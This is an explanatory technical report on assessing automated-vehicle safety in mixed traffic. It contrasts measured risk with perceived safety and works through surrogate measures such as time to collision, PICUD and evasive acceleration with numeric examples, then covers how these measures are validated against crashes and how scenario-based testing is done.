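# Assessing the safety of automated vehicles in mixed traffic when people's sense of safety differs from measured risk

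## What measured risk and perceived safety mean

An automated vehicle is one whose hardware and software drive it for some or all of a trip. Engineers and regulators judge its safety by estimating how much harm it is likely to do, using crash records, tests and recorded traffic movements. Passengers, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians judge it by how safe they feel in or near it. These judgements often differ. People may feel frightened near a vehicle that seldom hurts anyone, or relaxed in one that is close to the limit of what it can handle.

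### Automated driving and mixed traffic

In European Union law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together carry out the whole driving task on a sustained basis within a stated operational design domain. The driving task includes split-second actions, such as steering to stay in a lane, and decisions that take seconds, such as whether to overtake. It does not include choosing the destination, so a passenger who enters an address is not driving.

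Most of the field describes these systems with the six levels in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE, an international body of automotive engineers. Level 0 is no automation and Level 5 is full automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, but a person is still the driver. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready. *Highly automated vehicle* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, describes such a vehicle as one that works within its domain without a human as fallback.

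A level describes the feature in use, not the whole car. The same car may drive itself in a motorway jam and offer only Level 2 help in town. The level also depends on the roles that the design gives the driver and the system, whatever people do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. Driverless operation means that no human driver is in the vehicle. Level 4 operation can include one, and developers often test Level 4 systems with an employee behind the wheel.

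The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, gives the examples of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. It treats the stated domain as part of a developer's promise to the public. Only a Level 5 system has an unlimited domain, according to the standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. A risk figure holds only for the domain it came from, so a good crash record on wide, dry streets is poor evidence of the same vehicle's safety in sleet.

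*Relational Archetypes* (2026) defines mixed traffic as a flow of manually driven and autonomous vehicles in varying proportions, and notes that the human drivers are sometimes angry, aggressive or vengeful. That definition covers only vehicles. An assessor also has to include the pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists who use the same streets, especially because they have no vehicle body to protect them. They are usually called vulnerable road users.

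### Measured risk

Measured risk combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. Conventional safety engineering multiplies the two, as Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) note in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*:

risk = probability × severity

When several kinds of event are possible, the total risk is the sum of each one's probability times its severity. Suppose an analyst gives a scrape a severity of 1 and a serious injury a severity of 1,000. One scrape in every 10,000 trips then carries the same risk as one serious injury in every 10 million trips, 0.0001 per trip. Because the analyst chooses the weights and the total doesn't show which kind of harm it came from, it is worth reporting minor and serious harm separately as well.

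The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, builds on the same idea. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out the standard's definitions. Harm is physical injury to people, a hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from a malfunction, and safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards, so the definition of safety includes a value judgement. The definition of a hazard leaves out dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as a system in working order that cannot recognise a person lying in the road. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with these.

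Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, break the probability of harm down further into how often the source of a hazard occurs, how long the vehicle spends in situations where someone could get hurt, and how likely it is that harm can still be avoided. The second factor matters because a vehicle that fails to slow down endangers a pedestrian only when one is near.

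They also describe a misunderstanding that runs through much of the public argument. Engineers use "safe" in a relative sense, meaning that the risk is low enough. Dictionaries, some legal writing and perhaps the general public tend to use it in an absolute sense, meaning that there is no risk. No vehicle in open traffic can meet that standard, and one cautious enough to come close would be of little use for transport. The EU regulation uses the relative sense. It treats a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

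Evidence for measured risk comes from crashes, tests and near misses. Crashes are the most direct evidence, because the harm has happened, but they accumulate slowly. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, note that misjudged gaps or blocked views at a junction can persist for years before they cause enough crashes to show up in the statistics. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) notes that crashes are also rare and random, and that crash reports contain little about what the road users were doing beforehand.

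Developers can assess safety without waiting for harm by running the system in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global UN rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, and they require evidence from all three, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The EU regulation sorts test scenarios into ordinary ones, critical ones such as heavy rain or low sun in the cameras, and ones in which a component fails. But a test covers only what somebody thought of, and Nolte and colleagues stress that developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road.

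Data on near misses come from observing ordinary traffic. Cameras, laser scanners or drones record each road user's position and speed, and analysts use these records to compute surrogate safety measures, which are proxies for crash risk when no crash occurs. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. Using near misses to assess risk relies on what road-safety researchers call the safety pyramid, in which uneventful interactions are the most common, near misses are less common, and injury and fatal crashes are the rarest. Because near misses are more common than crashes, researchers can gather evidence quickly.

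Crash risk estimated from close calls is still an inference, and it requires evidence that those close calls are associated with crashes. Salah and colleagues conclude from their review that no single measure is valid everywhere. They also warn that if the tracking software loses a cyclist behind a bus or swaps the identities of two cars, the resulting paths can be too unstable to support any conclusion about a conflict.

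### Perceived safety, trust, comfort and willingness to use

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels or judges a situation to be. Perceived risk is the same scale reversed. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, treat perceived risk as the user's assessment rather than a physical quantity. A passenger who reports feeling unsafe therefore does feel unsafe, but may well have misjudged the danger on the road.

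Researchers have not agreed on a definition of perceived safety. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, collected several. The first is a belief about how automated vehicles will affect a person's well-being. The second is a climate in which people feel relaxed, safe and comfortable. The third is security from accidental, but not deliberate, harm. Because the second definition includes comfort, researchers who use it cannot find out whether feeling safe and feeling comfortable differ.

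Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something. Perhaps the most cited definition, according to Nordhoff and colleagues, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor that party. So trust is placed in the vehicle or the technology and can last from one trip to the next, while perceived safety can change within seconds. A passenger may trust the vehicle and still feel unsafe when a lorry swerves into the lane.

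Trust and perceived safety are linked, though it is less clear which affects the other. The doctoral thesis *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) reports that trust fell after high-risk encounters, and Nordhoff and colleagues found a strong positive link between trust and perceived safety in their survey of drivers of partially automated cars. They modelled trust as a result of perceived safety, while other researchers have modelled perceived safety as a result of trust.

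Comfort is broader than perceived safety. *AV-Occupant Perceived Risk Model for Cut-In Scenarios with Empirical Evaluation* (Barendswaard and Tong, 2024) divides an occupant's comfort mainly into perceived risk and motion comfort, which covers smoothness of ride and motion sickness. An occupant can therefore be uncomfortable from carsickness without feeling in danger.

Willingness to use a vehicle is a decision that also depends on expected benefits such as convenience. Perceived safety may influence it less than one would guess. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers...*, call the evidence inconclusive because in some studies perceived safety predicted the intention to use automated cars, but in their own earlier survey it did not directly influence how much drivers used partial automation.

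A questionnaire can measure perceived safety separately from related attitudes. The one in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) has separate statements on trusting the technology, expecting a comfortable ride, being concerned about safety and using an automated vehicle if one were available. The same term can also mean different things in different studies. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) uses "psychological safety" to mean perceived safety during an interaction, whereas Sirgabsou and colleagues use it to cover trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support, with perceived risk as one part of trust. Assessors comparing studies should therefore check the wording of the questions that people answered.

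### Whose perception

Results about perceived safety are hard to interpret without knowing whose perception was measured. A passenger in a Level 4 vehicle has nothing to do, while a supervising driver has to notice danger and act on it. Supervising drivers include people using ordinary Level 2 cars and employees testing Level 4 systems. Several of the surveys and models in this field concern Level 2 cars, which are not automated driving systems. Their findings about people who must watch the road may not apply to passengers who don't have to.

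Drivers of other cars, pedestrians and cyclists all have to guess what an automated vehicle will do next, and pedestrians and cyclists face much greater harm if they guess wrong. None of these people chose to take part. In *Perceived safety and predictability of human/AV interactions*, Figalova, He and colleagues (2023) studied the views from inside and outside the vehicle together because the two are interdependent. The vehicle's movements depend partly on the people around it, and its passengers need to be able to make sense of those movements.

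People who have never encountered an automated vehicle base their opinions on news, conversation and general attitudes to technology, not on any particular manoeuvre. Their opinions can still determine whether a city allows the vehicles, and they differ between groups of road users. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Hulse and colleagues that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

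The same event can feel dangerous to one person and safe to another. When a vehicle overtakes a cyclist closely, for example, the cyclist may be terrified while the vehicle's passenger may not notice.

### Four cases, and what each mismatch costs

Setting measured risk against perceived safety gives four combinations.

| | Feels safe | Feels unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A driverless taxi slows early for a zebra crossing, and the pedestrian walks across without a second look. | The taxi stops in the middle of an empty-looking street for a child whom the passenger cannot see, and the passenger thinks something has gone wrong. |
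| **Unsafe** | After months of trouble-free trips, the driver of a Level 2 car reads messages while it approaches roadworks that the system handles badly. | A vehicle turns across the path of an oncoming van with too small a gap, and the people in both brace for a crash. |

Both scales are continuous, so an event's place in the table depends on the threshold chosen for each scale. Changing the threshold for acceptable risk moves events from one row to the other, even though nothing on the road has changed.

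When a safe vehicle feels unsafe, people act on the feeling. A supervising driver may intervene unnecessarily, as He, Happee and Wang (2023) point out in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*. Barendswaard and Tong also connect high perceived risk with distrust, manual intervention and rejection. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take over, but may not book again. If the vehicle is safer than the drivers it would replace, refusing to use it lets some avoidable crashes happen. Sirgabsou and colleagues argue that physically safe but unusual behaviour can look dangerous, or even threatening, when people get no clear sign of what the vehicle will do next.

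An unsafe vehicle that feels safe is a worse problem than a safe one that feels unsafe, because people are not on guard. According to earlier research reviewed in *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), people who drive with automation and never encounter its limits soon overestimate it and become careless. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and report that too much trust was associated with drivers taking their eyes off the road and even falling asleep. To prevent this, researchers usually propose calibration, which means matching people's trust to what the system can do. Passengers in a Level 4 vehicle have nothing to supervise, but misplaced confidence can cause harm in other ways, for instance when a pedestrian steps into the road because these vehicles have always stopped before.

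How safe people feel can also change the risk. In virtual reality, pedestrians rated automated trucks as more threatening, yet in some conditions their objective safety margin was better. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) offers risk compensation as the likely explanation, meaning that people who felt threatened were more careful about when they crossed. Making the trucks look friendlier could therefore remove some of that caution, so an assessor would need to measure both perceived safety and objective risk again after such a change.

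### The order of an assessment

An assessor first defines the operational design domain and lists the people whose safety and perception are at stake. Before any results come in, the assessor should write down the acceptance criterion, which is the condition the system must meet before deployment. The assessor next measures risk in traffic scenes and then runs tests, including some with human road users who react to the vehicle. Asking people how safe they felt during the same events lets the assessor compare each rating with the measured risk at that moment and look for the cause of any gap. Once a fleet has driven far enough, the assessor compares its crash record with the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers. The deployment decision draws on evidence of both measured risk and perceived safety. Monitoring continues after deployment, as the new UN rules require.

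## Measuring risk in a scene with several vehicles

Most surrogate safety measures describe two road users at one moment. To assess a busy scene, an analyst computes them for each pair of road users and then combines the results. Both steps rest on assumptions about how people and vehicles will move next, and changing an assumption can change the assessment of the same scene from dangerous to safe.

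### The common measures and their thresholds

Suppose two cars are travelling in one lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 12 m apart. Let d be the gap, v_F the follower's speed and v_L the leader's speed. Time headway is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position:

headway = d / v_F

Here it is 12 / 30 = 0.4 s. The leader's speed does not enter the formula, so the headway would be the same if the leader had already begun to slow down. TTC does include the leader's speed:

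TTC = d / (v_F − v_L)

The two speeds are equal, so TTC is undefined. Some analysts use the inverse, (v_F − v_L) / d, which is zero at equal speeds and negative when the leader is pulling away. *Integrating Naturalistic Insights in Objective Multi-Vehicle Safety Framework* (Del Re, Aghanouri and Olaverri-Monreal, 2024) sets the inverse to infinity for vehicles that are not on a collision course. This is probably a mistake, because high values on the paper's scale mean danger.

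The deceleration needed to avoid a crash, often shortened to DRAC, assumes that the leader keeps its speed. The follower then has to lose the speed difference before it uses up the gap. Losing a speed difference Δv at a rate a takes a relative distance of Δv² / 2a, and setting that distance equal to d gives

DRAC = (v_F − v_L)² / 2d

when the follower is faster, and zero otherwise. For the two cars it is zero. Some papers, including the one by Del Re and colleagues, omit the two, which doubles every value.

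PICUD, the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration, drops the assumption that the leader carries on. It is the distance left between the cars if both brake to a stop at the same rate α and the follower starts braking after a reaction time t:

PICUD = (v_L² − v_F²) / 2α + d − v_F × t

del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2022), in *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, use a braking rate of 3.3 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 s. At equal speeds both cars need the same braking distance, so the first term is zero and PICUD is 12 − 30 = −18 m. The negative sign means that the follower hits the leader.

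PET, the time gap between two road users at a shared point, applies when paths cross. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) computes it for pedestrians who walked in front of an automated vehicle, as the vehicle's distance when the pedestrian left its path divided by the vehicle's speed. A car 12 m away and moving at 10 m/s would give a PET of 1.2 s. When one car follows another, the shared point is the leader's current position, so PET equals headway.

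Del Re and colleagues took the thresholds below from earlier work, except for the PICUD limit, which comes from del Re and Olaverri-Monreal. In the last column, the leader has slowed to 22 m/s while the gap is still 12 m.

| Measure | Usual thresholds | Both cars at 30 m/s | Leader at 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headway or PET | conflict below 1 s, critical below 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| TTC | conflict below 1.5 s, critical below 1 s | undefined | 1.5 s |
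| Inverse TTC | conflict above 0.67 per second, critical above 1 | 0 | 0.67 per second |
| Required deceleration | conflict above 3.3 m/s², critical above 5 m/s² | 0 | 2.7 m/s² |
| PICUD, 1 s reaction | dangerous at 0 m or less | −18 m | −81 m |
| PICUD, 0.2 s reaction | dangerous at 0 m or less | +6 m | −57 m |

When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, TTC and the required deceleration indicate no danger, headway is borderline critical, and PICUD with a 1 s reaction time indicates a crash. The results differ because TTC and the required deceleration are calculated as if the leader keeps a constant speed, while PICUD is calculated as if the leader brakes hard. Tailgating is dangerous mainly because the leader might brake, so an assessor who relied on TTC alone could record no conflicts on a motorway full of tailgating cars.

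When the lead vehicle travels at 22 m/s, the missing factor of two changes the classification from safe to critical. The required deceleration is 2.7 m/s², but the formula without the factor gives 5.3 m/s².

The thresholds for a dangerous encounter are set by convention. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), there is no consensus on which time-to-collision (TTC) values signal danger, except for very low ones, and many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Ozone* that definitions of a conflict vary so much between studies that their event counts are hard to compare. An assessor who reports a number of near misses should therefore state the formula, the threshold and how the vehicles were assumed to move.

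### Human and automated followers

When both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, PICUD reduces to d − v_F × t. The follower then stops in time whenever its reaction time is shorter than its headway, so the usual 1 s headway threshold allows for a driver who takes about 1 s to react.

At the gap where the human driver crashes, an automated follower that began braking after 0.2 s would stop with 6 m to spare. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, argue that TTC and PET do not transfer directly to mixed traffic because they are based on the limits of human perception and reaction. A short TTC may not be dangerous for a vehicle that responds quickly, and a short PET may occur because two road users have agreed who goes first. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*,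 also urge care with measures such as TTC, because early researchers designed them to analyse human behaviour.

This does not justify relaxing the thresholds for every automated vehicle. The 0.2 s delay is an assumption, and the real delay includes the time the system takes to recognise that the car ahead is braking, which may be longer in rain or glare. The calculation also assumes that both vehicles brake equally hard. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated follower at only 6 m/s², the leader stops in 56 m, while the follower needs 81 m including its reaction distance. That difference of 25 m exceeds the 12 m gap by about 13 m.

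PICUD also depends on which vehicle is behind. If the automated car leads and a human driver follows, PICUD is −18 m however quickly the automated car reacts. The assessor should use the reaction time and braking ability of the vehicle behind, and try a range of values for both.

### Newer measures

When paths merge or cross, TTC can also keep falling while the danger fades. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cars merging at an intersection, where one braked to let the other go. As the danger faded, two versions of TTC that allow for sideways movement kept falling, to 1.37 s and 1.64 s, then jumped to infinity as soon as the cars were no longer on a collision course. When TTC was lowest, an extra acceleration of only 0.07 m/s² would have prevented a collision.

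Cheng and colleagues propose to measure that effort directly. Their evasive acceleration is the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that keeps the outlines of two road users from overlapping:

EA = min |a| such that r(τ) + ½aτ² stays outside the collision zone for all τ from 0 to T

Here r(τ) is the relative position that the two vehicles would have after τ seconds without any evasive action, and T is how far ahead the analyst looks. In a side-on crash in Hunan, China, the evasive acceleration rose from 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 s before impact to 32 m/s² at 0.1 s before, by which time no car could have avoided the crash. This measure handles merging and crossing better than TTC does, but like TTC it doesn't detect steady tailgating. For the two cars 12 m apart at equal speeds, it is zero if the analyst extrapolates at constant speed.

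Other researchers have replaced fixed thresholds with a comparison to the distances that road users normally keep in a given context. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) sets out the theory, which treats a conflict as an extreme case of those distances. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, turned this idea into the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM). A neural network trained on recordings of ordinary driving estimates the usual distribution of gaps for the given speeds, directions and vehicle sizes. The score is the share of those gaps that are wider than the observed one.

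Suppose the median gap at 30 m/s on some motorway is 36 m and the logarithm of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. If gaps follow a lognormal distribution, as GSSM assumes, a 12 m gap is tighter than about 99% of them. On another road, where drivers habitually leave 15 m, the same gap is tighter than only 67%. Cars need the same stopping distance on both roads, so the lower score reflects a local habit of tailgating. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, make the more general criticism that a rare arrangement of vehicles may be harmless and a common one may be hazardous.

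A model that learns from recordings of ordinary human driving still compares an automated vehicle with human habits. Elayan and Kontar instead fitted a version to the spacing around Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles in Washington, D.C. Their model's estimate of the gap was wrong by 6.4 m on average, more than half of the 12 m in the example. They set the boundary for high risk at the 97th percentile of the scores. Some moments will always lie above such a boundary, however safe the fleet is, so it can identify events worth examining but cannot serve as a pass mark.

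Li and colleagues bring crashes back into the training. Nobody can say what the exact risk was at each moment before a crash, but it is often clear which of two moments was more dangerous. Their model learns from pairs in which one moment is closer to the impact, or comes from a conflict while the other comes from uneventful driving, or differs only in having a smaller gap or a higher closing speed. If R is the score, the model sets the probability that moment i is riskier than moment j at

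1 / (1 + e^−(R_i − R_j))

and adjusts the scores until they fit the known orderings. The result ranks moments by danger and does not give a crash probability.

### From pairs to a whole scene

The simplest way to combine the scores for each pair is to keep the worst one. Elayan and Kontar score an automated vehicle against every road user in its detection range and take the highest value at each moment. Adding a third car to the example shows why every neighbour has to be included. This car is 12 m behind the automated follower, and its human driver takes 1 s to react. If all three cars brake at 3.3 m/s², the automated car stops 6 m short of the leader, but the third car hits the automated car. An analyst who looked only ahead of the automated car would find nothing wrong, whereas the worst pair, the automated car and the one behind it, gives −18 m.

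Scoring a vehicle only by its most dangerous pairing with another road user misses the danger that comes from several of them together. A vehicle with a pedestrian ahead and a lorry close behind is at greater risk than one with only the pedestrian ahead, because braking for the pedestrian brings the lorry closer. Both vehicles may still get the same score.

Adding up the scores for each pair of vehicles takes every neighbour into account. Del Re and colleagues score a safe pair 0, a conflict 0.5 and a critical pair 1, then add the scores using weights for each neighbour's position, which they check against how human drivers react. With equal weights, two conflicts count as much as one critical pair. A plain sum also rises with the number of vehicles nearby, so dense but orderly traffic can score higher than a single imminent crash. Adding is sound when each term is a probability of harm multiplied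 by its severity, but scores of this kind are not calculated that way.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, describe the whole scene at once rather than one pair of vehicles at a time. They divide the space around the vehicle into six regions, ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side, and record the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle in each. These measurements and the vehicle's own speed give 13 numbers, and the positions of two pedestrians bring the total to 17. They then use recorded driving to look for a set of collision-free scenes that the vehicle almost never leaves, and calculate an upper limit on the probability of leaving it. The method does not assume that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction, which they say is mostly untrue in mixed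 traffic.

The description contains the pedestrians' positions but not their speeds. A cyclist crossing from the side is not among the 17 numbers and counts only as a disturbance. An empty region gets low-risk values, so a region that looks empty because a van blocks the view may get them too. The method also needs a great deal of data, because 17 numbers with ten levels each allow 10¹⁷ combinations and any recording covers a tiny part of them.

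Another approach is to predict how everyone will move and check whether the predicted paths collide. This can represent a driver who brakes because the car in front has braked. Li and colleagues point out that developers usually train the predictors to reduce the average error, but risk depends on rare movements that barely affect that average. A predictor's average error can therefore fall without improving the risk estimate.

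Chain reactions are hard to detect by measuring vehicles in pairs, because each pair can look acceptable even as the braking gets harder from car to car. Elayan and Kontar divided the follower's acceleration by that of the automated vehicle ahead. Most ratios were below one, meaning that followers changed speed less sharply than the automated vehicle, but some were well above one. If every driver in a line braked 20% harder than the one in front, gentle braking of 3.3 m/s² by the first car would become 8.2 m/s² by the sixth, about the limit on a dry road.

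A risk calculation leaves out any road user the sensors miss. Salah and colleagues compare the main ways of recording traffic at a junction. Roadside laser scanners measure distance directly, up to about 100 m, but lose range in heavy rain, fog and snow. Cameras record a flat image from which depth must be estimated, and they work poorly in darkness and glare. Drones can record the whole junction from above but can fly only briefly.

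Small errors also matter. Zheng and colleagues report a mean speed error below 0.3 m/s in their converted recordings, which is good for the field. But if the speeds of the cars at 30 and 22 m/s were each wrong by 0.3 m/s in opposite directions, TTC would be 1.4 or 1.6 s, on either side of the usual threshold. TTC is sensitive to speed errors because it divides by the difference between two speeds. *HERMES* (2026) cites a finding that PET from automatic tracking was generally more robust than TTC, though both were less reliable than the same measures computed from accurate reference paths.

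### How well the measures predict crashes

The validity of a surrogate measure depends on whether it is used to rank locations, recognise a dangerous moment or estimate a crash rate, and the evidence differs for each use. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) frames the debate over validity around whether conclusions from surrogates agree with conclusions from crashes.

Surrogate measures of risk, such as traffic conflicts, are fairly good for ranking locations. *PRISA* (2026) cites validation studies in which conflict measures from simulated traffic correlated significantly with recorded crashes at junctions with traffic lights. *Simulating the Unseen* also describes surrogate measures as reliable for ranking severity, but not for quantifying absolute risk.

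Li and colleagues tested whether the measures detect dangerous moments, using recordings of people driving instrumented cars from two American projects, the 100-Car study and the larger SHRP2 study. They took 180 sequences leading to a crash or near-crash and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, and crashes from SHRP2. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the average share of safe sequences that trigger a warning when the threshold is low enough to catch at least 90% of the dangerous ones. The warning time is the longest average achieved with at least 90% of warnings correct.

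| Measure | False alarms, 100-Car | False alarms, SHRP2 | Warning time, 100-Car | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 20% | 48% | 3.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage (a predicted PET) | 16% | 56% | 2.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index (evasive deceleration needed) | 16% | 55% | 3.5 s | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 17% | 24% | 3.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Model trained on crash comparisons | 3% | 14% | 4.3 s | 6.0 s |

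On the 100-Car recordings, the simple measures did about as well as GSSM. On SHRP2, their false alarms more than doubled, and a better threshold would not have helped, because the calculation already covers every threshold that catches enough crashes. The model trained on crash comparisons had the fewest false alarms in both sets, although its accuracy also fell on roads and drivers outside its training data. When Li and colleagues trained it on simulated conflicts alone, it was nearly useless on real ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 80%.

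A weighted combination of time advantage, the emergency index and GSSM reduced false alarms on the 100-Car recordings to about 4%, from 16 or 17% for each measure alone.

Even these low rates would produce many false warnings in everyday traffic, where dangerous sequences are far rarer than in the test. If one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, a 3% false-alarm rate would give about 300 false warnings for each real one.

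Cheng and colleagues compared 658 reconstructed crashes with 44,180 conflicts that ended without a crash, recorded in Germany, China and the United States. They set each measure's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the non-crash conflicts. At those thresholds, evasive acceleration flagged 76% of the crash moments in the last 1.5 s before impact, compared with 53% for a two-dimensional form of the required deceleration and 48% for two-dimensional TTC. The median warning came 1.2 s before impact with evasive acceleration, but 0.4 s with ordinary TTC and 0.3 s with the ordinary required deceleration, which is too late for a driver who needs 1 s to react.

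All the measures were weaker further from the impact. At 3 s before impact, the probability that a crash scored higher than a harmless conflict was about 0.69 for evasive acceleration and 0.57 to 0.58 for ordinary TTC and required deceleration, where 0.5 is guessing. The crashes and the harmless conflicts came from different collections, so some of the separation may reflect how the data were gathered. Both this team and Li's tested measures they had designed themselves, and neither study tested crashes of automated vehicles separately.

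Estimating a crash rate is harder than recognising a dangerous moment. The usual tool is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extends the pattern of the worst observed events to worse ones that nobody has yet observed. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies it to near misses recorded by the sensors of Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company. The analyst keeps only encounters beyond a threshold, for instance those with a PET below 1 s, and fits a curve to how far beyond it they go. The probability that an encounter goes beyond the threshold by more than x is

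P = (1 + ξx / β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. A PET of zero means that the second road user arrives just as the first leaves, so the analyst reads the crash probability at x = 1 s.

The estimated crash rate depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With β = 0.2 s, a shape of −0.1 gives about one crash in 1,000 such near misses, while a shape of +0.1 gives about 17 in 1,000. Both curves may fit a modest sample of near misses about equally well. *Simulating the Unseen* objects that these assumptions about the tail are strong and hard to verify. An assessor who uses the method should report the range of crash rates that plausible shapes allow, and compare it with actual crashes once enough have occurred.

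### Choosing measures for following, merging and crossing

Westhofen and colleagues recommend starting from the application when choosing measures. The assessor lists the scenes that matter, decides whether the measure has to work in real time or only afterwards, and checks which dangerous scenes each candidate would miss. The aim is to choose a set of measures that miss different scenes. None of the measures in this section accounts for how badly people would be hurt, so the assessor should also record speeds and the types of road user involved.

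When one vehicle follows another, TTC or the required deceleration shows whether the follower is closing in too fast, and PICUD shows whether it could stop in time if the leader braked. Headway adds little when PICUD is available, but it is easy to measure and does not depend on an assumed braking rate. The assessor should compute all of these measures for the vehicle behind the automated one as well as the vehicle ahead.

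Merging creates new pairs of vehicles to assess. Before the merge, the assessor needs a predicted PET at the point where the paths meet. Del Re and colleagues place that point where more than half the merging vehicle's width would be in the other's lane. Evasive acceleration or two-dimensional TTC can be used for vehicles closing at an angle. Once the vehicle is in the lane, headway and PICUD apply to its new neighbours in front and behind. TTC alone is not enough, because a car that cuts in closely while travelling faster than the one behind is not on a collision course. Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal left out TTC and the required deceleration for this reason when they studied lane changes after overtaking.

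When road users' paths cross, ordinary time-to-collision (TTC) is often infinite because they are not due to reach the same point at the same time. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the natural choice, but Salah and colleagues stress that it can be observed only after the event. Observed PET suits comparisons of junctions or software versions, while a live warning needs predicted PET, which *PRISA* describes as PET computed from forecast paths. Evasive acceleration is a useful second measure when road users are on a collision course, especially with pedestrians, who often come close to vehicles without much danger.

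The assessor can assume that a cyclist is about to appear from places hidden from view. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and a parked van hides the cyclist until the car is 12 m away. With a reaction time of 0.2 s, the car must brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, which is hard but possible. With a reaction time of 1 s, only 2 m would be left and the car would have to brake at 25 m/s², which no car can do. A driver with that reaction time would have to approach at about 7 m/s to stop in time by braking at 5 m/s².

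## Testing with human road users who react to the vehicle

Surrogate measures describe encounters that have already happened, but before deployment an assessor has to estimate how a vehicle will cope with new ones. The usual method is scenario-based testing, in which the assessor divides driving into types of scene, tests the vehicle in many versions of each, and adds up the risk. This suits hazards such as rain and sharp bends, which the vehicle does not affect. People are harder to include because they respond to what the vehicle does.

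### From traffic data to a risk estimate

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a procedure that fits the UN's approach to testing. The assessor first collects scenarios that represent the operational design domain from experts, crash databases and recordings of everyday driving.

The assessor then estimates exposure, meaning how often each type of scene occurs. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) does this by tagging recorded driving with labels such as "lane changing" and "leading vehicle", searching for the combination of tags that defines a scene type, and counting the matches per hour.

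Each scene type has many versions. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) distinguishes a functional scenario, such as a car cutting in, from its concrete versions, each with an exact gap and exact speeds. Testers often run more of the difficult versions than traffic would supply, because most ordinary ones are uneventful. They then have to weight each result by how often that version occurs:

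P(collision) = Σ p(x) × P(collision in version x)

Here p(x) is the share of real encounters that match version x. If 1% of cut-ins are tight and the vehicle crashes in one in 10,000 of those and none of the others, then P(collision) is one in a million.

Simulation can cover many versions quickly, and tests on a track and on public roads check whether the simulation is accurate. Op den Camp and de Gelder stress that test results have value only if the developer has validated the models behind them, including those of people.

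For each simulated collision, the assessor also estimates how badly people would be hurt. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) estimates the probability of a serious injury from a model of the impact for crashes between vehicles, and from the impact speed for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The last step is to add up the scene types:

risk = Σ exposure × collision probability × severity

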